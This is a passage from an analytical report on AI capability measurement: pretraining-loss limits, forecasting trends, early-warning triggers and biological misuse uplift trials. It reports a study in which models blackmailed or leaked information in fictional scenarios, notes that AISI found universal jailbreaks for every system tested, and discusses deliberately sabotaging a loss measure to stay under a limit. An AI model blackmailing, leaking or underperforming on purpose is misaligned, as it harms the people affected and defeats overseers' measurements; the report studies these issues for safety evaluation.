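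The acceleration is harder to interpret because neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. The Epoch index and the loss had also disagreed earlier, when the index began rising faster in April 2024 while OpenAI's loss was barely moving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports this faster rise in the index.

On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason for longer before answering. The indexes let models use many tokens, so a model can score higher by using them better even if its loss hardly changes. The share of OpenAI's progress that came from each source may have varied from year to year. This would explain both disagreements, but it is a hypothesis from a research note that METR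 says had less review than its usual reports.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and wants to work on shared measures. He thinks people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they don't yet know how reliably they can align AI systems. He calls loss an excellent research tool, since developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

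One limitation of pretraining loss is that it doesn't reflect what happens to a model after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, such as a correct proof or working code. This can make the model much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Pachocki acknowledges this limitation.

The table shows three pairs of models with similar pretraining loss but very different scores on Epoch AI's index. Kaplan uses the GPT-4o and Claude pairs as examples. The GPT-4 pair comes from Don't Worry About the Vase, which found little difference between the two models in OpenAI's loss data. The scores are Epoch AI's, rounded to whole numbers.

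| Earlier model | Index | Later model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | GPT-5.2 | 152 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128 | o3 | 147 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142 |

For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on this scale. The gaps depend somewhat on the version tested. Epoch AI scores the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134, which would reduce the last gap to under 8 points. But the uncertainty ranges for the two OpenAI pairs don't come close to overlapping, so measurement error probably doesn't explain those gaps. A limit based only on loss would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as roughly equal, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 could do far more.

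This is consistent with Pachocki's view that pretraining supplies the intelligence that other methods harness, since reinforcement learning may work much better on a model that already predicts well. But it means that loss alone can't measure what a finished system can do. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for additional measures, and the obvious candidates are capability tests. A workable limit would therefore bring back many of the problems that loss was supposed to avoid.

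Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards riskier training. A company that has reached the limit can't improve its model's predictions any further, but it can still make the model more capable through reinforcement learning. This training rewards results, and a model may learn to get the reward in ways its developers didn't intend. A limit meant to give safety researchers more time could therefore shift effort to the part of training where unintended behavior is most likely to develop. How serious this risk is depends on whether the agreement also covers later training.

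### Comparing companies that divide text differently

Even companies that want to follow a common limit can't directly compare their published losses. They test on different texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes from a given text.

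Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000-character passage, and each has a total loss of 200. One company's tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its model's loss is 200 / 250 = 0.80 per token. The other company's tokenizer divides it into 320 smaller tokens, so its model's loss is 200 / 320 = 0.625 per token. With a common limit of 0.70 per token, the second company would have to stop while the first could continue.

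Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing losses without adjusting for this would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. He complains that OpenAI left others to explain why its rule would need adjusting to be fair. Several OpenAI researchers responded that Pachocki hadn't proposed a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy.

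Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, gives 0.20 for both models in the example. Agreeing on a text is harder than this calculation. If the companies published the text, it could end up in their training data, and a company might not want to share its private code with rivals. An independent body could keep a secret collection of new writing and code and run every company's model on it, but the companies would have to give that body access to unreleased models.

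Tokenizers could also distort OpenAI's own series. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to divide text into fewer tokens. If it divided the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become about 0.96, even though the model predicted the text equally well. That increase would cancel out more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. The tokenizer could therefore explain some of the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve, but a change in 2024 wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026.

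### Gaming a limit, and the alternatives

Companies usually game tests to make their models look better, but under a limit on pretraining loss they would gain by making them look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks this would be easy with perplexity, because a developer could raise it while doing only trivial damage to the abilities it cared about. For example, it could train a model to predict one style of code badly and leave the model's other abilities almost untouched. Kaplan also lists gaming among the drawbacks.

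Davidmanheim argues that a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures. This is reasonable if a company is only drifting towards whatever makes its figures look good, because loss covers every token of a large text, with no scaffold to weaken and no small set of questions to avoid. But Davidmanheim concedes that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, so the argument holds only if developers are honest or outsiders choose the test text.

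Stein-Perlman's larger objection applies to any limit on model capability, however accurate the measure. While a company waits at the limit, its researchers can keep finding better training methods. The company could then advance very quickly once the limit is lifted, and if another country stole the methods, the pause would probably end at once. He also doubts that anyone can find strong evidence that it is safe to continue, which Pachocki's milestones are supposed to provide. Without that evidence, developers would have to stay at the limit indefinitely or cross it on weak evidence.

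He would rather cap computing power. A cap could slow research as well as training, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Regulators can also count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. His next choice is deployment lags, which delay the use of new models.

The main weakness of compute caps is that computing power is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A cap on individual training runs might therefore miss some very capable models. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, makes a similar argument for perplexity, which falls whether a model improves through more computing power or better methods. But Kaplan also thinks computing power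 may be the most important resource for AI research, which supports capping a company's total supply even if capping single runs would do little.

Delaying deployment gives outsiders time to test a new model and prepare defences, but it does less to reduce the risks from a model that a company is already using to build its next one, unless the delay also covers internal use. Davidmanheim agrees with Stein-Perlman that a limit on pretraining alone can't be enough. He would first halt all training until developers agreed on the rules.

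### Knowing the loss without knowing the abilities

Any text contains some things that even a perfect model could not predict, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. Loss therefore has a floor, though nobody knows where it is, and only the loss above it is avoidable. On OpenAI's dataset, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only a seventh if it were 0.20. Pachocki recognises that near the floor, small improvements could correspond to very large advances.

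The link between loss and usefulness also isn't fixed. Cornelißen points to work by Google DeepMind researchers showing that a model with lower perplexity isn't necessarily better.

An older forum comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, argued that loss on a standard collection of English text doesn't explain why a model at 0.80 bits per character should be useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. It added that people at OpenAI may have believed bigger models would become interesting, but couldn't have said in advance at what size. When Pachocki's figures came out, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

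A biosecurity official who learned that next year's model would reach a pretraining loss of 0.69 could reasonably expect it to be more capable overall, but wouldn't know from the loss alone whether the model could guide a novice through a laboratory procedure.

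## Predicting particular abilities, in present and future models

A general score is most useful when nobody has tested the ability that matters. A company may know how its new model does at mathematics and coding but have no results yet on laboratory biology, and a government planning two years ahead can't yet test the models it is planning for. Both have to infer the particular ability from a general score. This works fairly well for coding and similar technical work, but there is much less public evidence that it works for some of the abilities that worry people most.

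### How closely particular abilities follow a general score

Ho and colleagues compared models' actual benchmark scores with the scores implied by their capability index. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the index's accuracy, because each benchmark's own scores helped to set the index numbers. Zhu's test was fairer because it excluded the benchmark being predicted, and the average of the other scores still accounted for 77% of the variation.

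The evidence is best for the engineering side of AI research. METR's software and machine-learning tasks cover much of that work, and the index predicted models' time horizons on them with an R² of 0.85. Predicting time horizons from GPQA Diamond alone, a test of graduate-level science questions, gave an R² of 0.75. The advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath gave 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a near-perfect fit is easy to get with so few.

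A program can check the answers to all these tests. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. This fits METR's results, in which models that matched experts at programming designed no useful evaluations. An index built mostly from checkable tasks may therefore overstate how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

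Cybersecurity ability should follow general ability fairly closely, because hacking relies on reading and writing code and a program can usually check whether an attack worked. Ho and colleagues' data include one hacking benchmark, Cybench. For biology, their benchmarks test scientific knowledge but not whether a model can guide someone through a laboratory procedure. The specialised biological tools that RAND rated "Red" would score close to zero on any general index. None of the benchmarks tests persuasion, so the index's good average fit is not evidence of how well it predicts persuasive ability.

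### Capability, task success and safety scores

A general score might also predict how safely a model behaves. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (July 2026) examined this with up to 22 models that nine organisations released in 2024 and 2025. They measured general capability by combining GPQA Diamond with 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. This measures a model's knowledge but not its planning or tool use.

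They then compared capability with results from three other tests. In the first, models acted as customer-service agents for a shop and had to complete 40 tasks. In the second, they made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The third used 50 forbidden requests with three published jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Wang and colleagues later repeated the last two tests with more models.

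The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). Wang and colleagues scored every test so that higher means better or safer. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models behaved less safely.

| Result compared with capability | First set of models | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
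| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

A correlation of +0.60 is useful but far from decisive. If the scores follow a bell curve, the more capable of two randomly chosen models would also be better at the customer-service tasks about 71% of the time. By the same calculation, the more capable model would be less safe about 65% of the time with a correlation of −0.44, and about 55% of the time with a correlation of −0.16, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

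The samples are too small to show whether the correlation for blackmail and leaks is positive or negative. With 21 models, the standard approximate 95% interval around −0.44 runs from about −0.7 to almost zero. Among the 19 models added later, the correlation was +0.07. Newer models might differ from older ones, but the interval for the change between the two sets includes zero, so the change might also be chance. The difference between the first two rows of the table is more certain. Within the original set, capability correlated with better task performance but not with better behaviour, and this contrast remained when Wang and colleagues left out any one model or organisation.

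A model's maker was often more informative about its behaviour than its general score. Among organisations with at least three models in the enlarged set, the maker accounted for roughly a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking, and more than half of the variation in jailbreak resistance, after adjusting for capability. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%.

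In their audit, Wang and colleagues mainly checked whether four published safety benchmarks for AI agents can substitute for one another, and found that they can't. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks to carry out. But it had the worst score on one measure from R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, because it labelled nearly all the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

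R-Judge has a flaw of its own. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, that is 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe to some extent.

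Wang and colleagues' early results also show that small samples can easily mislead. Across seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, suggesting that the two conflict, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many published claims about dangerous abilities rest on similarly few models.

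### Removing one ability from a capable model

Correlations can't show whether a developer could build a model that is strong in general but weak at one dangerous task. The Chinese company Moonshot tried something close to this. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

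The removal therefore took away 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. This slightly understates the effect, because a point is harder to gain near the top of a test. The loss is about 27% of the gain when measured by the odds of success, on the S-shaped curve that the capability index uses, so most of the improvement remained on either measure.

The likely explanation is that general skill at coding and solving problems carries over to hacking. A model that understands how a program works can often figure out how to break it without having studied attacks. Some relevant material may also have remained in the training data, since ordinary programming texts discuss security flaws. Removing more of it might have lowered the score further.

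This is one company's result on one test, which isn't enough evidence to draw the same conclusion about biology. A rare laboratory technique may be harder to work out from general principles than a software attack, in which case removing knowledge of it would work better. But the result suggests that a developer who makes a model much better at programming should expect it to become better at hacking too, even after trying to prevent that.

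### Extending a trend

Forecasters usually predict the abilities of future models by extending a trend. They choose a measure, plot the best models' scores against their release dates, fit a line and continue it. In doing so, they assume that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate.

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining 0.55 index units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Their formula for converting index units into time horizons multiplies the horizon by e³·⁶⁹ for each unit, so in a year it grows by a factor of

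e^(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6

This growth rate means a doubling about every 4.1 months, though the paper gives 5 months in one place and 4 in another. The interval for the growth rate corresponds to doubling times of 3.4 to 5.0 months. Kinniment and colleagues published a figure of about 3.6 months in November 2026, which is within this range, so the forecast has been fairly accurate so far.

Some of the remaining difference may come from METR's tasks rather than from the models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the horizons of seven models on METR's original tasks and on the revised set from January 2026. Each doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that ratio, a doubling time of 4.1 months on the old tasks would become 3.4 months on the new ones without any change in the models. The adjustment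 is rough because it rests on only seven models and METR has changed its tasks again since January.

The choice of starting date matters more. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days, or 6.4 months, over the whole period of its data. At that rate, horizons would become about three times as long in ten months, compared with about seven times as long if they doubled every 3.6 months.

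Ho and colleagues also extended their line to October 2028, when they expected the best models to reach 4.4 units. They translated this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, but their own formula gives a different answer:

exp(3.69 × 4.4 − 4.58) ≈ 115,000 minutes, or about 1,900 hours

That is 48 working weeks of 40 hours, or 11 weeks of working day and night, neither of which matches the figure of 17 weeks. The converted figure is also extremely sensitive to its inputs. Adding three years of growth to GPT-5's score gives 4.3 units instead of 4.4, which alone reduces the horizon to about 1,300 hours. Growth at the bottom of the 95% interval gives about 440 hours, and growth at the top gives about 5,000. A forecast this uncertain can support the claim that models will probably handle much longer tasks in 2028, but not a plan that depends on how long those tasks will be.

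It isn't clear what a horizon of 1,900 hours would mean. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but most projects that take a person many months consist of shorter tasks. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some managing the work of others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

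Costa's audit also found too little public data for forecasts based on computing power. Of 62 AI systems, only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a time horizon from METR. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a METR horizon, and none of the closed systems from 2026 had an estimate of training computing power. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 73% of the quantitative results. Those results all rely on the same tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect the whole trend.

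### How earlier forecasts turned out

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025) predicted scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. It used a model's release date to predict the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then used that rating to predict the benchmark score. It gave separate forecasts for agents with a basic scaffold and for agents whose makers had put more work into elicitation.

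| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, basic scaffold | Forecast for January 2026, strong elicitation | When strong agents would reach a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | no forecast | no forecast |

For RE-Bench, Apollo Research expected agents with a basic scaffold to reach expert level, a score of 1.0, around December 2026.

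The software forecast was reasonably good. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, between the two forecasts and closer to the higher one. Some of the forecasters had worried that their numbers were too low, because they had fitted the method almost entirely to models that predated the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the forecast for strong agents on this benchmark was slightly too high.

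The RE-Bench forecast fits METR's report that by November 2026 it often couldn't find experts who beat the best models at programming and optimisation. But the forecast's 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so it would have been hard to prove wrong. In cybersecurity, models were already close to the maximum score on the AI Security Institute's short tasks in May 2026, which suggests that the December forecast for mastery of Cybench was, if anything, late. These tests differ from the ones in Apollo Research's forecasts, so the comparison is loose.

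Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct a prediction while the measure is changing. In January 2026, her median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result, she called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, which is close to her January median.

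But her revision may have been right. A 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 68 hours by November. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high, which its very wide interval allows, or the new tasks give shorter horizons than the old ones, which were the kind her March guess was about.

Straight-line forecasts also miss changes of pace. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this more systematically by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data, checking how well each predicted later results, and repeating the process as more data came in.

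Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI separately estimated that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October.

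The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the measured acceleration may be limited to mathematics and programming. If so, forecasts of hacking ability should probably use the faster trend, while forecasts of persuasion or laboratory skill need separate evidence.

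Results from inside companies are another reason for caution. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could reliably do in the company's own research grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

The largest disagreement is over what happens if AI speeds up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if this effect compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. A straight line through the same past data does not imply this. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fitted its data about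 equally well and couldn't determine a precise growth rate, so past scores alone can't settle the disagreement.

### Early warning from easier abilities

Because forecasts are uncertain, developers also look for precursors, which are easier abilities that a model would need before it could do something dangerous. For example, a model that can't find flaws in a small program is unlikely to break into a well-defended bank's network. If a developer acts when the precursor appears, it has time to prepare. The gap between the level of ability that triggers action and the level that would be dangerous is called the safety buffer.

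How large the buffer must be depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them and how long it needs to respond. If time horizons double every *d* months, the developer tests every *T* months and safeguards take *R* months to put in place, the dangerous horizon should be longer than the trigger by a factor of at least

2^((T + R)/d) × E

where *E* allows for users who later draw more out of the model than the evaluators did. Suppose that 40-hour tasks would be dangerous, the developer tests every six months, and it needs three months to respond. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons could grow 5.7 times before the safeguards are ready. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, a larger token budget multiplied the horizon by about seven. With *E* = 7, the buffer has to be a factor of 40, so the developer would have to act when models could do one-hour tasks.

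A buffer can be too small even if the precursor improves steadily, because many dangerous projects require a chain of successes. If each step of a 32-step attack succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds about 3.4% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 97% raises that figure to about 38%, an elevenfold increase that an evaluator might not expect from a seven-point rise in the single-step score.

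Infrequent testing and slow review can also use up the buffer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 16 weeks later, which is long enough for time horizons to double at the current rate.

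Even an attentive developer may not know whether a model has reached the trigger. Since July, one of Anthropic's triggers has been progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main estimate from a capability index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The trigger lies within the range of uncertainty, so the index isn't precise enough to tell whether Anthropic or Cotra is right. METR adds that much of the confidential evidence it saw also had several plausible interpretations.

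The most serious problem is that a dangerous ability may have no precursor. People tend to learn skills in a familiar order, but AI systems don't have to. The models that answered expert-level science questions but miscounted objects in a picture didn't follow that order. A model might likewise become able to do something dangerous without first passing the easier test that evaluators chose as a warning, for instance by using a method that doesn't need the tested skill.

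Frequent testing and wide margins reduce the first two dangers considerably. In the earlier example, if the developer tested every month and could respond within a month, the buffer would fall from a factor of 40 to about 10, and the trigger would move from one-hour to four-hour tasks. If the evaluators also improved their elicitation enough that users could later only double the horizon, the trigger could be 14 hours. Developers can also test models during training, and Apollo Research has called for outside assessments of training runs to become standard.

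A drawback of wide margins is that they impose safeguards on models that aren't yet dangerous. A good buffer should produce a warning while the risk is still low, as METR thought might have happened at Anthropic. But people who have to delay a product may see such a warning as a false alarm, and several of these warnings could tempt a company to move the trigger.

If a dangerous ability has no precursor, a wider margin doesn't help, because there is nothing to measure the margin from. Evaluators can still test for the ability directly, and testing often would shorten the time it goes unnoticed. But the first positive result would mean the model already has the ability, so safeguards that take months to build would have to be ready beforehand.

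## From ability to misuse: attackers, obstacles and measured uplift

A model's dangerous ability leads to misuse only if someone wants to cause the harm, gets access to the model, attempts the attack and manages the parts the model can't do. To estimate the risk, analysts break this path into factors and ask how the model changes each one.

### The chain from attackers to damage

The simplest version multiplies four numbers:

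expected harm per year = N × a × p × D

N is the number of people or groups who would consider the attack, a is the chance that each tries it in a given year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a success. Suppose 1,000 people would consider an attack, 1% of them try it each year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs £10 million. The expected harm is £2 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 5%, the expected harm rises to £5 million a year, so the model's marginal risk is £3 million a year.

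Easier attacks may also attract more attackers. If the model doubles the share of people who try, the expected harm becomes £10 million and the marginal risk £8 million. Uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who don't, would miss more than half of this increase. Researchers ask every participant to attempt the task, so they can measure only the change in p.

Marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends using the tools an attacker already has as the baseline, and these now include other AI models. But the main biology trials compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, so they estimate the effect of having capable models at all, which may be much larger than the effect of releasing one more. Comparing each model only with the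 one before it can hide a large total increase. Even if no single release looked alarming, ten releases that each raised the success rate by a fifth would together multiply it by about six.

Safeguards can reduce the number of people able to use a dangerous ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, reports finding a "universal jailbreak", one that works across many harmful requests, for every system the institute tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer forbidden biology questions, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. AISI expects a novice would take far longer, so a safeguard that experts can defeat may still stop many of the people counted in N.

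### Novices, experts and states

CSIS compares an attacker's skills, money, equipment and contacts to the rungs of a ladder, which has to be tall enough to reach a gate. AI can supply some missing rungs, such as an explanation or working code, but not others, such as enriched uranium. How much a model helps therefore depends on which rungs the attacker already has.

The table uses invented numbers to show how one model could affect three kinds of attacker.

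| Attacker | Success without the model | Success with the model | Relative increase | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 times | 4 |
| Expert | 20% | 30% | 1.5 times | 100 |
| State programme | 90% | 92% | 1.02 times | 20 |

The novice has by far the largest relative gain, but 25 attempts by novices add as many successes as one attempt by an expert. Novices are therefore the greater worry only if enough of them are willing to try. A state may gain little in its chance of success but still save time or hide its work better.

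Some of AI's most striking biological results have been useful only to experts so far. CSIS describes a study from August 2026 in which researchers used specialised AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The project needed expert scientists, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so it provides little evidence of what a novice could do and more of what a well-equipped laboratory could do.

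The line between the two groups may be moving. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding assistants are reducing the experience in computational biology needed to modify specialised biological models.

### What improving one step is worth

Most serious attacks require several steps, and an attacker who fails at any of them fails altogether. With five independent steps that each succeed 60% of the time, the chance of completing all five is

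0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%

Suppose a model makes one of these steps almost certain, raising its success rate to 95%. The chance of completing the whole attack is then

0.6⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 12.3%

An evaluator who tested only that step would measure a gain of 35 percentage points, while the success rate of the whole attack rose by 4.5 points. The attacker would do slightly better with a model that raised every step from 60% to 66%, which would bring the overall success rate to 12.5%. A model that helps a little with every step can therefore matter as much as one that helps a lot with a single step.

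How much an attacker gains from improving one step depends heavily on how often that step already succeeds. Multiplying one step's success rate by some factor multiplies the whole attack's success rate by the same factor. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time can't improve by more than a factor of 1.7. But if four steps each succeed 60% of the time and the fifth only 5%, the attack succeeds 0.65% of the time, and raising the fifth step to 60% makes success 12 times as likely. Before choosing proxy tasks, evaluators therefore look for the obstacle that stops most attackers.

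The calculation also assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. But a careful and skilled person is likely to do well at most steps. In the extreme case, where the same 60% of people succeed at every step, the chance of completing all five is 60%. Multiplying the success rates of separate tests can therefore make an attack look much harder than it is.

Retries matter even more. If an attacker can see that a step has failed and try it up to three times, each step succeeds 93.6% of the time and the whole attack about 72% of the time, even if the attacker's skill doesn't improve. This assumes that failures are due to chance. Someone who has misunderstood the task will probably fail in the same way again, unless a model can explain what went wrong.

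### Biological uplift on paper

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Odds are not the same as probability. They are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 10% chance of success corresponds to odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 0.52, and converting back gives

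0.52 / (1 + 0.52) ≈ 34%

If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about 34% of the AI group would have done so. The ends of the interval correspond to 24% and 47%. The same odds ratio means something quite different from other starting points:

| Success with the internet alone | Success with 4.7 times the odds | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 times |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 times |
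| 50% | 82% | 1.6 times |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that success was "almost five times more likely". That figure is roughly right only if very few people in the internet group succeeded.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found an effect of similar size on a wider range of work. They gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight biology test sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, between three and four times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is also an odds ratio.

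On three of the four test sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may come from having more time. Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so those results depend heavily on a few individuals.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help, so the novices were failing to use some of the models' ability because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A benchmark can therefore overstate what a novice gets from a model today. Novices could also gain a lot by learning to rely on the model more, even without a new release.

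### The 153-person laboratory trial

A person with a feasible protocol must still be able to carry it out. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran a trial that summer to find out.

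*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial that randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without human guidance. Their tasks used safe materials and represented the main skills involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

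The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Such a wide interval means the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the work was much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

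The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and a higher chance of detecting the 4.7-fold increase that AISI found for written protocols. So these models probably didn't help novices finish the laboratory work nearly as much as they helped AISI's participants write protocols.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, the task with the most successes, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison leaves out anyone who gave up. More people in the AI group than in the internet group also reached each of the intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, except for one of the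 22.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% chance that AI helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished, but it uses much more of the data.

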